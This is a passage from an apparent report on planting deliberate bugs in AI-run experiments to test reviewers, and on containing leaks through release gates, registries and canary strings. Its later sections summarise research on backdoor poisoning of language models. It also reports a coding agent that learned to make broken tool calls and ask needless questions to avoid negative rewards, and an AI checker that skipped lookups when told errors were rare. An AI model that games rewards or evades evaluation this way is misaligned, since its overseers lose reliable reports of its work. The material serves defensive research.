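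Some flaws take far longer to find. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) gave teams of researchers up to seven hours to reproduce results from published social science studies, find known coding errors in them, and propose further tests. On average the teams missed 85% of the known errors, which would put κ in the tens of hours. Yet teams working without AI that found a major error took less than two hours on average to find the first one, including time spent reproducing results. A single κ can't describe both the errors people find in minutes and those they never find. When a control has been omitted, the time a reviewer spends with the files may matter less than whether they think to ask for one.

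The model also leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that an experiment has at most one flaw and that reviewers decide in advance how long to check. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time no longer held, but trusting the work too much still never reduced misses.

Planting flaws probably affects real reviewers less than it affects the reviewer in the model, because people adjust only partly to how rare flaws are and reviewers know that most of the flaws they find are planted. The laboratory can measure the effect by comparing how long reviewers keep packages open before and after the drill begins.

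### Catch trials or a second reader

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, psychologists Weijia Chen and Piers Howe tested whether planting targets is a better use of people's time than a second review. In the Australian state of Victoria's breast screening service, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. Volunteers followed a similar procedure to search artificial images. In the alternative, only one person read each image, which halved the reading. The researchers used the time saved for catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. They told the volunteers about these images because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

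In the first experiment, volunteers looked for a faint letter T. In the second, they looked for the blurred discs described in the section on feedback.

| | Letters | Blurred discs |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that catch trials raised hits | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds that they raised false alarms | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Odds that they raised sensitivity | 3 to 1 | Slightly below even |
| Time to decide "no target", two readers | 13.5 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
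| Time to decide "no target", catch trials | 22.8 seconds | 14.9 seconds |

Catch trials raised both hits and false alarms for letters, as they had for discs, without clearly improving sensitivity. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend testing the method in a clinic. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, and most volunteers were students with no medical training.

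The workload was equal only in the number of images. With letters, people took 69% longer to decide that an image had no target, so the catch trials used more time than the second reader they replaced. With discs, those decisions took the same time as before. A laboratory can't tell in advance which pattern its reviewers will follow. The catch trials made targets much more common than any practical drill would make bugs, so the slowdown in a laboratory should be smaller. But most reviews end in approval, so even a 10% slowdown in approvals would add a few hundred hours a year.

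### What AI checkers find

AI checkers now find most planted errors, and they are improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models detect errors in economics papers that evaluate government policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99% when each paper contained a single error. Over the past year, the lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold. The checkers found a smaller share when a paper had several errors, and their confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip.

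Older models did worse on other material. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, he deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. These errors resemble the omitted controls that are hardest to notice in AI-run experiments. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a laboratory gains more by combining different models.

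Instructions matter almost as much as the choice of model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models a one-sentence request for a referee report, the models found 64%, 44% and 11% of the errors planted in machine learning papers. With long, detailed instructions, they found 81%, 72% and 51%. Checkers also don't always use the tools they are given. One coding agent could download the cited papers but never did, so it missed most of the false citations in the astrophysics papers. The benchmark does not cover missing controls or experiments too weak to support their conclusions, so these rates are little evidence of how well checkers would find such flaws.

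A checker's beliefs about the work also affect how carefully it checks. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every wrong figure when he told it the true error rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in nine. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error. A laboratory that wants its AI checker to expect more errors can write a higher rate into the instructions without planting bugs.

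### Who deals with the checker's flags

Running a checker costs little. Skepthical, a system of several AI agents built by Zubeldia and colleagues, cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, so 3,000 papers would cost around $7,200. Checking an experiment with code and logs would cost more, but far less than an hour of a reviewer's time. The larger expense is paying reviewers to deal with what the checker reports. On unaltered machine learning papers, Skepthical raised 6.6 issues per paper. Only 4% of these were clearly false, and someone has to decide whether the rest matter.

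In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature and its sister journals, some written by people and some by AI. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, judging 6.6 issues would take longer than the hour a reviewer spends on the experiment.

The agent that ran the experiment can handle many of the errors that automatic checks catch, so reviewers don't have to. In five runs of *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that writes research papers, these checks stopped 85 errors and sent each one back to the agent that made it, which fixed it in the same stage. The checks also raised eight false alarms. Some of the errors were minor, such as a table too wide for its column, so 85 is not a count of serious errors, but reviewers still benefit from not having to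 read about the minor ones.

An AI checker can partly replace a second reviewer. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, a second human reviewer raised about 26% of the first one's criticisms, and an AI reviewer raised 27%. Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding people, because pairs of AI reviews overlapped far more (21%) than pairs of human reviews (3%). Of the best AI reviewer's criticisms, 86% were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

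### Reviewers who work with an AI's help

Giving reviewers an AI assistant does not necessarily help them find more errors. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article or code themselves.

| Average per team | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
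|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |

Teams with an AI assistant found about one fewer major error than teams without one, after adjustment for differences between the teams (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7 fewer). They weren't reliably faster either. The assisted teams also missed four percentage points more of the errors that the organisers already knew about, but that difference could easily be chance.

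The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and today's models would give much better help. It is still a warning for laboratories, because people may look less carefully when they expect an assistant to catch problems. It is safer to run the AI checker and fix what it finds before the review, so that the reviewer then reads the package independently. A drill can show whether reviewers with an assistant still find bugs that the assistant misses, if the planted bugs are of that kind.

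### Comparing an hour of each

The table compares three ways to spend about 880 hours, the time used by a drill with 150 planted bugs. The drill's figures are the rough estimates from the section on injection rates, and they leave out any extra time spent on other experiments. The figures for second reviews assume that the first reviewer misses 30% of errors and the second finds 17 of every 30 missed errors, as in the earlier example with easy and hard errors. The last row assumes that an AI checker finds half of the errors that reviewers miss, and that experts spend nine and a half minutes on each issue it raises.

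| About 880 hours spent on | Extra real errors found if 20% are flawed | If 1% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Planting 150 bugs | 7 | 3 |
| Second reviews of 880 experiments | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| Judging an AI checker's flags on 840 experiments | 25 | 1 at most |

When errors are common, second reviews find about four times as many as the drill does. If agents fix most of the flagged problems themselves, AI checking takes far fewer hours than the table shows, so a laboratory with many real errors should start with AI checking. It can then use second reviews for the experiments where a mistake would do the most harm.

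When only 1% of experiments are flawed, none of the three is efficient. The drill seems to do best, but its estimate is the least certain, and if each review took five minutes longer, the reviewer time would rise to about 370 hours per additional error found. A laboratory with so few flawed experiments could give a second review to the 10% with the most at stake, which would take 300 hours a year.

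A drill takes much less time to measure how well reviewers catch errors than an expert audit, which scores them on real errors. If two experts spend four hours each on 100 experiments, the audit takes 800 hours. If 20% of the experiments are flawed, it finds about 20 errors that can be used to score reviewers. That is 40 hours per error, compared with about six per planted bug. The audit may still be worth the extra time, because its errors are real and the team can fix them. If only 1% of the experiments are flawed, the same 800 hours turn up about one error, while 60 planted bugs take less than half that time and give the team's detection rate to within about 11 percentage points.

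## Keeping planted bugs out of results and decisions

The laboratory has to make sure nobody relies on the false result that a planted bug produces. In the worked example with test questions in the training data, the altered package reports a gain of 3.5 points for a method that doesn't help, and recommends the method for a larger model. Acting on that recommendation could waste far more computing time than the drill used.

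### How a planted bug escapes

Suppose the reviewer approves this package on Tuesday and the organiser plans to reveal the bug on Thursday. The false result could spread in several ways.

| Escape route | Example |
|---|---|
| The reviewer approves the package | The approval automatically starts a training run on the larger model. |
| Someone quotes the result before the reveal | A team leader puts the 3.5-point gain on a slide on Wednesday. |
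| Another AI agent builds on it | An agent reads the report and designs three follow-up experiments around the method. |
| Someone merges the branch | The script with the incomplete filter becomes part of the shared code. |
| The builder leaves | The package stays on a shared drive, and nobody still there knows it is false. |

A merge probably does the most damage, because the incomplete filter then lets test questions into the training data of experiments unrelated to the drill, and deleting the altered package doesn't undo that.

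A planted item can escape even after someone has found it. In January 2010, Slovak border police hid explosives in a passenger's luggage at Poprad airport to test their sniffer dogs. A dog found them, but 90 grams flew to Dublin, according to DW's *Security botch-up*. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* explains that the dog's handler removed one batch, left for another job before removing the second, and forgot to come back. A drill organiser could similarly go to a meeting after a reveal and forget to delete the planted copies.

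A result can also spread long before anyone has finished checking it. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to their detectors. According to LIGO, the scientists on duty noticed it almost immediately and alerted outside partners, who pointed several telescopes at the supposed source. The scientists learned that the signal was fake six months later.

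### Separating the copy from the original

The builder should alter a copy of the experiment, not the original. If the copy has no permission to change the shared code, nobody can merge it by accident. But if the copied scripts still point to shared folders, rerunning them could overwrite the real results or save the contaminated model where other experiments will load it. The builder can prevent this by giving the copy read-only access to everything outside its own folder.

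The copy has to take the original's place in the queue, or the reviewer will see two versions of one experiment. Physicists searching for dark matter use a similar method called salting, in which they add fake events to their data. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) describes keeping the fakes secret until the analysis is final. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that one team replaced 393 real events with fake ones and restored the originals just before the final calculation.

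The laboratory must also hold the original until someone has reviewed it. Otherwise its owner might quote a result that nobody has checked, or the reviewer might compare the two versions and spot the change. The hold fails if the owner already knows the numbers, or if someone releases the original early to meet a deadline. Secrecy is also hard to enforce among colleagues. A technical note from LIGO describes its secret signals as blind "only by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find the evidence.

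### A registry with two custodians

If the builder leaves, the registry is useful only if someone else can open it. The dark-matter experiment LUX kept its fake events in a restricted database, and *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) describes how the database's custodian revealed them at the end. A laboratory should have two custodians in case one is ill or resigns, and neither should review experiments in the drill.

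Without an agreed record of what was planted in the Slovak case, officials gave conflicting accounts. Fox News reported that Irish officials believed the police had put nine bomb components in nine passengers' bags at two airports, while Slovak officials said the police had attached two caches to one man's bag. Maintainers had no list of the planted patches during the Linux kernel study either.

A registry can still be wrong. When LIGO and Virgo opened the sealed envelope describing their fake signal, the description didn't match what the analysts had found. The team that planted the signal had used old software with two bugs, which made the source look like a different kind of merger in another part of the sky. The registry should therefore include a software-generated comparison of the files in the original and altered packages, as well as the builder's description of the bug.

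Custodians also need a way to confirm that a surprising find is real. When LIGO's detectors picked up their first real gravitational wave in September 2015, one scientist immediately concluded that a colleague had added a test signal without flagging it. In a recollection published by LIGO, he describes asking the colleague most likely to have done it, then suspecting the team in charge of secret signals. LIGO checked its systems at once and found no trace of a planted signal. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reports that LIGO planted no secret signals in that observing run and had no plans to do so again. LIGO still adds test signals that its analysts know about, as *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (2026) describes.

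### Expiry and tracking

Altered packages can expire automatically in case someone forgets to withdraw them. On a set date, such as a week after a package reaches the reviewer, software blocks access to it, returns the original to the queue and notifies both custodians. Expiry doesn't remove files that someone has already downloaded or numbers already copied onto a slide.

The laboratory can give every package a random identifier and have each new experiment record the identifiers of everything it uses. If an altered package escapes the drill, software can follow these records to list all the work that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Sound packages need identifiers too, so that having one doesn't reveal that a package was altered. Tracking fails when a person retypes a number, or when an agent carries a conclusion over in its notes without recording its source.

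Once a false result is in an agent's notes, it can be hard to remove. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 74 of them, the agents kept and reused wrong information. The agents or their tools responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never completely removed the wrong information. Restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

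Those were the agents' own errors, mainly in answering questions, so planted results may spread differently. Still, just telling an agent to ignore a false result would be unwise. It is safer to end the run and start a new one from instructions and notes that never mentioned the result.

Dependent work can also build up quickly. *The LUX-ZEPLIN Event as Hyperfine Spectroscopy of Composite Dark Matter* (2026) cites at least nine other papers from the same month that try to explain one unusual event in a dark-matter detector. The event was not planted, but a planted result that looked as exciting could attract as much attention.

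### The release gate and the stop procedure

The release gate guards against planted bugs that a reviewer has missed and approved. It checks the registry for the identifiers of a package and of everything the package depends on. If it finds a match, it blocks the release and alerts the custodians. LIGO similarly carries its records of test signals through to publication. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), the public data files mark every second that contained a known test signal, so that outside researchers can exclude those seconds.

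The gate should check every package as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone else can see the approval. If it checked only altered packages, the delay would reveal which ones they were. It should also block the release whenever it can't reach the registry. The laboratory needs a gate wherever work can leave review, including merges into shared code, publication, large training runs and any library of past results that agents read. A gate can't stop someone from mentioning a result in conversation, so only the reviewer and the drill's staff should have access to an altered package before the decision.

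The last safeguard is a stop procedure for escapes that nobody planned for. For example, if a manager moves up the date of a large training run that depends on an experiment in the drill, a custodian should be able to stop all planting, reveal every bug still in circulation and restore the originals. With 150 planted bugs a year and a one-week expiry, only about three would be in circulation at a time, so stopping loses very little data. The procedure fails if the person who notices the problem doesn't know whom to call, or if nobody answers.

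### How short the path to publication can be

These checks have to work quickly in a laboratory where AI agents also write and publish the papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, an average of one every two and a half hours. The finished papers were on a public web page, and the system posted its code, logs and drafts online. Volunteers later reviewed 140 of the papers and flagged integrity problems in 39.

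If a laboratory ran a drill in a system this fast and waited two days before revealing each planted bug, the system would finish about 19 more papers in the meantime, and any of them could build on the planted result.

Tang and colleagues also submitted three of the papers to arXiv after what they call a minimal human integrity review. The review covered facts, citations, consistency with the code and logs, safety-related claims and disclosure of AI authorship, but left the experiments and results unchanged. A volunteer had raised integrity concerns about the files underlying one of the three papers.

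A consistency check like this would probably miss a well-made planted bug, because the builder has rerun the experiment so that the code, logs and numbers agree. The check also covered only one of the two ways to publish, since the same papers were already on the public web page. A release gate for arXiv alone would have had the same gap.

### The leak arithmetic

In the running example, reviewers miss 45 of the 150 planted bugs each year. If the release gate fails 1% of the time, an average of 0.45 bugs a year get out, or about one every two years. The chance of at least one leak is 36% in a single year and 90% over five years.

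A second gate reduces the number of leaks by an amount that depends on how often it fails when the first gate has already failed:

leaks per year = 45 × 0.01 × chance that the second gate also fails

| Chance that the second gate also fails | Leaks per year | Average time between leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, if the gates are independent | 0.0045 | 222 years |
| 10% | 0.045 | 22 years |
| 50% | 0.225 | 4.4 years |
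| 100% | 0.45 | 2.2 years |

The 222-year figure is unrealistic because two gates in the same laboratory are unlikely to fail independently. If both look up identifiers in the same registry, a bug the builder forgot to record will pass both. Wang and colleagues mention earlier research in which checking an AI agent's work added little when the checker had no more information than the agent.

The second gate should therefore work without the registry. For example, someone could rerun the untouched original code and check that it produces the number about to be published. In the worked example, the original code produces no gain, so the 3.5-point gain would fail this check even if the registry had no entry for the bug. When rerunning would take too much compute, comparing the number with the original's saved results would work nearly as well.

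A planted bug can get out even after it is found, as the Slovak explosives did. If only the gate kept all 150 altered packages out of use, 1.5 a year would get through. Most of the 105 packages with a found bug will never reach the gate because reviewers send them back. But an agent might then fix the reported flaw in the altered copy and continue from there, so the organiser should ensure that all further work starts from the original.

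To be 95% confident that its gate fails less than 1% of the time, a laboratory would need about 300 attempts without a failure. At 45 missed bugs a year, that would take more than six years. A custodian can instead send 300 dummy packages through the gate in an afternoon. This tests whether the gate recognises what is in the registry, but not whether the registry is complete.

Planting fewer bugs also helps. If 60 are planted a year, reviewers miss 18, and 0.18 a year get past a single gate. Even the original 0.45 a year is far less than the 180 real errors that reviewers miss each year when 20% of experiments are flawed, but those errors would exist without the drill.

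### Why the clean version still needs review

After the reveal, the original experiment, without the planted bug, goes back into the queue as unreviewed. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who spotted a projected threat had to analyse the X-ray image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. A drill also needs a second review when the reviewer misses the planted bug, because they approved a different version of the experiment.

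If 20% of experiments contain real errors, about 30 of the 150 originals have one. Reviewers would catch about 21 of these and miss 9. Skipping these reviews could therefore let through 21 more real errors a year, far more than the 0.45 planted bugs that get past the gate. If only 1% of experiments contain real errors, the reviews would catch about one a year, which is still more than the number of planted bugs that get past the gate.

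A planted bug can give the reviewer a reason to stop looking, and it can also change how they interpret the original result. In the worked example, a reviewer who learns that leaked test questions caused the 3.5-point gain may assume that the original result of no gain is correct. But suppose the agent had also, by its own mistake, trained the model with the new method for too few steps. The method might then help after all, and the reviewer would be more likely to overlook the agent's mistake after learning about the planted bug.

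LUX had a similar experience with real data. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team identified two groups of anomalous real events after it removed its fake ones. The second review in a drill should likewise cover the whole package, not just the lines that the builder changed.

### Planted falsehoods in the scientific literature

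A label inside a document doesn't reliably stop people from using it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether AI models would repeat false information. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in 2024. The name given for the lead author translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up.

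Chatbots described the condition as real anyway. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that a paper in a peer-reviewed journal had also cited it as an emerging condition. On 30 March 2026, Cureus retracted a study of dark skin around the eyes by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (*Retraction*, 2026) over three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the retraction. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April, 23 months after posting it.

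These papers were public from the start and had none of the safeguards a drill would have. But they show that even an absurd falsehood can get past AI models and human authors. Planted bugs are much more plausible, and the people who quote a result often haven't read the full report.

An altered experiment left in an old archive could also resurface as a real one years later, after everyone involved in the drill has left. In 2025, the journal Medicine published a case report about a man whose heart was in his abdomen, apparently copied from a 2015 April Fools' joke. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* says the journal retracted it a week after the magazine first wrote about it.

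### What to do after a leak

The laboratory should first notify everyone who may have used the false result. The Slovak officer waited from Saturday until Monday to tell his superiors about the missing explosives. The Irish Times' *Slovak telex said no threat from explosive* reports that the message to Dublin went to a baggage-handling company that received hundreds of such messages a day. The company said the police should have phoned the airport authority.

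The custodians should say in the notice which result is false, when it got out and what people should stop doing. They should send it to named people and ask each one to confirm reading it. If a training run is already using the result, the custodians should phone whoever can stop the run. They should describe the leak as a failure of the drill, without naming the reviewer who missed the bug, because the laboratory has promised to keep individual results private.

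The correction must reach everyone the false result reached. If the result appeared in a paper, the laboratory should withdraw or correct the paper and state publicly that the flaw was planted. Quietly replacing the file would leave earlier readers with the wrong number. The laboratory can publish the result from the original version, without the planted flaw, but only after someone has reviewed that version.

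The team then uses the tracking records to find work that depends on the false result, and searches slides, messages and agents' notes for numbers that people copied by hand. It should rerun any experiment that used the result, reconsider any decision based on it, and check for other leaks by the same route. When *Medicine* retracted the case report about the misplaced heart, it also retracted five other papers with shared authors (Retraction Watch, 2025).

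Planting should stop until the custodians know which safeguards failed and have fixed them. If they can't fix them, the laboratory can limit the drill to practice sessions on marked copies of past experiments. After the Dublin flight, Slovakia similarly continued to train its sniffer dogs but banned putting real explosives in travellers' luggage (The Slovak Spectator, 2010).

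## Keeping planted bugs out of training data

A planted bug can get into training data even if no one publishes the result or acts on it, because AI laboratories train new models partly on records of earlier work. An altered package leaves many such records, including code, logs, review comments and the reviewer's decision. If a model is trained on a false record, the laboratory may need to train it further to undo the effect, and that may only partly work.

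Anthropic describes a leak of this kind in the system card (safety report) for its model Claude Opus 4. An early version sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's own safety experiments. The model's training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from those experiments, but not the prompts explaining that the setting was fictional. Extra training mostly fixed the problem. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts changed the model's behaviour more broadly, but it could no longer rely on tests based on those experiments. An altered package without its registry entry has the same problem as those transcripts, because nothing in it shows that the result is false.

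### Routes into training

| Route | How a planted bug gets in |
|---|---|
| Code repositories | Someone merges the altered script, and the laboratory later trains a model on the repository. |
| Experiment logs | The laboratory trains agents on records of past runs, including the builder's rerun. |
| Review comments | A reviewer who missed the bug explains in a comment why the result is convincing. |
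| Agents' stored memory | An agent notes that the method gains 3.5 points and repeats this in later work that becomes training data. |
| AI assistants | A reviewer pastes the altered script into a chatbot, and the provider keeps the conversation. |
| Public benchmarks | The laboratory publishes its old planted bugs as a test for AI models, and a web crawler copies them. |
| Rewards | A training system turns approvals and rejections into rewards and penalties for the agent. |

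Companies already collect training data through several of these routes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists data from GitHub and the open web, and chats and coding sessions that users have allowed Anthropic to use. The data may also come from employees' use of internal models. A reviewer at an AI company who asks an internal model to explain an altered script could therefore be adding the script to the next model's training data.

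Planted bugs can reach training data even from a private repository. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but since April 2026 it has trained on individual users' exchanges with its coding assistant, Copilot, even in private repositories, unless they opt out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that these exchanges include code snippets and filenames. Business accounts are exempt, so the main risk is a reviewer who uses Copilot through a personal account.

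### How review decisions become rewards

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, already trains an agent on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe giving new versions of the agent to users, observing how they respond, and combining the responses into rewards. A laboratory could use its reviewers' decisions in the same way. With the experiment on duplicate documents, a planted bug would corrupt the reward as follows:

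1. The agent trains both models for the same number of steps and submits its package.
2. The builder makes a copy in which one model gets more steps, and reruns it.
3. The reviewer approves or rejects the copy.
4. The training system records +1 for an approval or −1 for a rejection.
5. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat work with a +1 and less likely to repeat work with a −1.

The damage depends on which version of the work gets the reward. If the altered package gets it, the 45 bugs that reviewers miss each year enter training as approved work, and the agent learns that unequal training steps are acceptable. If the agent's own record gets it, the agent is penalised for the 105 bugs that reviewers catch, though it did not make those errors. If 20% of experiments contain real errors, about 84 of those 105 penalties fall on sound work. The 45 approvals also reward originals that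 nobody has reviewed, and about nine of those contain a real error.

Review decisions are imperfect rewards even without a drill. With a residual error rate of 20%, reviewers approve 180 real errors a year, so approving 45 planted bugs as well would increase the amount of flawed work rewarded by a quarter. With AI checkers, reviewers approve only nine real errors, so the 45 planted bugs would make up five in six of the flaws they approve.

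Wrong penalties can also teach an agent to avoid being judged. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real time RL*, a summary of Cursor's post, reports that the agent learned to make broken tool calls to escape negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. If builders usually plant bugs in comparisons of training data, a research agent could learn to avoid those comparisons, even though it had been running them correctly.

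### Removing planted bugs by registry number

To prevent this, the laboratory can check every item against the registry before training. If an item's identifier belongs to an altered package, the software drops the package, the comments on it and the reviewer's decision. The agent's reward comes later, from the review of its original, unaltered work. This removes both the false approvals and the false penalties.

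The check has to happen before the first training run that could use the decision, which may be soon. Cursor releases a new version of its agent every five hours, according to daily.dev. If a laboratory trained that often and removed planted bugs only after revealing them two days later, nine versions of the agent could already have learned from the false reward. Holding back all review decisions until the altered packages have expired is safer. As with the release gate, delaying only the altered packages would reveal which ones they are.

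Like the tracking described earlier, removal by identifier misses anything that no longer has one, such as a copied function or a summary that lists no sources. A planted bug can also affect a score even if the score contains no text from the package. For example, if the laboratory trains only on the work of the agents with the highest approval rates, an agent's work could be excluded because its experiments happened to get many planted bugs.

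Searching for similar text catches some copies but also removes good data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes cutting documents into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and dropping any document if more than 40% of its sequences also appear in a benchmark. A script with a planted bug usually differs from the original by only a few lines, so a filter like this would remove the original too.

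### How canary strings work

A canary string is a unique marker placed in a file so that AI developers can exclude the file from training. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the idea to BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tests for language models. Its creators wanted every task and every discussion of the benchmark to carry the same string. The marker should be too long and random for anyone to type by accident. For example, a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

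A developer can filter training data by searching for the string and dropping any document that contains it. Someone can check for a leak later by asking the finished model to complete the string. A model that can do so has almost certainly seen it in training.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, describes the detection step in detail. The software first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then looks for near matches, because a model may remember the string imperfectly. For each stretch of text as long as the canary, it counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other and calculates:

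similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length

The canary has 28 characters, so one wrong character gives a similarity of 0.96. The string appears in both the benchmark's public files and a private set of questions. If a model reproduces it even though its developers never had access to the public files, the private set has probably leaked. A drill could get clearer evidence by using a string that appears nowhere else.

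A model's failure to reproduce the canary proves much less, since the model may have trained on a file without memorising the canary in it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a standard statistical test for whether a model has trained on a text gives no useful signal when the text appears only a few times. A team should use one canary for the whole drill, because a model is more likely to memorise a string it sees often. The team can use the packages' identifiers to trace which one leaked.

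### When canary strings fail

A canary string doesn't protect a paraphrase, because whoever rewrites the text leaves the string out. Anthropic filtered the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 using both canaries and text matching, but rephrased questions from a mathematics contest, official solutions and answers written by AI models still got through. On one of these questions, the model's reasoning led to the wrong fraction, but the model still gave the correct answer, 237, apparently from memory. Anthropic suggests adding canaries to models' answers as well as to the questions. In a drill, that would mean marking reviewers' comments and agents' summaries too.

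People can also delete the string, deliberately or by copying only the part of a file below it. And a canary in a public file works only if developers look for it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* says that Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company searches for the text of benchmarks instead of filtering by canary. In a reply below the post, someone with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models calls this the stronger method because it also catches test questions that have lost their canary. But according to the post, it misses any benchmark Google didn't think to exclude. That weakness matters more for a drill, since an outside developer can't search for planted bugs it has never heard of.

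Anthropic says it filters by canary, but the post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can both reproduce the BIG-bench string. This doesn't prove that either model trained on the benchmark itself, because, as *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out, the string also appears in other people's posts. But documents containing the string clearly do reach training data, so a laboratory can rely on canaries only in systems it controls.

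A laboratory that wants to publish its planted bugs can follow the release terms of *Tampered ML*. Ebadian and colleagues put some of their altered experiments online and share the rest with researchers on request. They ask people not to train models on the data, include a canary in the released files, and withhold the pipeline that produced the experiments. If the public part leaks into training, the private part can still serve as a test. Withholding the pipeline makes it harder for others to produce thousands of similar flawed experiments without a canary. Anyone with the files can ignore the terms, so a laboratory should publish only bugs it no longer uses in its drill.

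### Hiding the marker during the review

A reviewer who could see the canary would know which packages to search, and even much vaguer hints help. When Ebadian and colleagues told two AI models that one of two experiment designs contained a flaw, both models chose the sound design more often on difficult pairs.

AI checkers may recognise the string too. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro often assumes it is being tested when it isn't, and can recite the BIG-bench canary. A checker that sees a known marker might search harder than usual, so the laboratory would overestimate how many ordinary errors the checker finds.

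Adding the canary to some unaltered packages, as suggested earlier, hides which ones are altered, but a filter would then remove those unaltered packages from the training data too. It is simpler to keep the canary out of the files until the reveal. The storage system can hold each package's identifier as hidden metadata that the training software can read but reviewers and checkers can't.

The registry can also store a hash of each altered file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and any change to a file gives it a different one. The training software hashes every file it collects and drops those whose hashes are in the registry. In the example with leaked test questions, it would drop a copy of the altered script found on a shared drive, even if someone had renamed it.

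Metadata often disappears when someone copies a file, and a hash stops matching if someone adds a single space. The software can ignore spacing changes by removing extra spaces before calculating the hash. It can also hash each altered function separately, so that it finds a function copied into another file. Neither method catches a paraphrase. After the reveal, the marker no longer needs to be hidden, so the team should add a visible canary to every copy it keeps.

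### How much a small leak matters

A few documents can be enough to change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many it takes to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

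With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. So making up a tiny share of a large dataset doesn't make planted bugs safe, and a drill that plants 150 bugs a year passes 250 in its second year.

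More importantly, all 250 poisoned documents taught models the same response to the same phrase, whereas a drill's ordinary planted bugs are of many kinds, in different code, with no shared trigger phrase and no single behaviour to learn. They resemble the real errors already in the training data, most of which nobody has found.

A drill that puts the canary string only in altered packages could accidentally create a trigger. The string would always appear next to flawed work, so a model trained on those packages might learn to produce flawed experiments whenever it sees the string. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is another reason to filter by the registry first and not depend on the canary.

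Later training doesn't always remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, but they didn't test whether backdoors survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this on smaller models that can run commands. In the largest, with 4 billion parameters, one type of backdoor still worked about 12% of the time after the final stage. On ordinary requests without the trigger, the models almost never showed the harmful behaviour.

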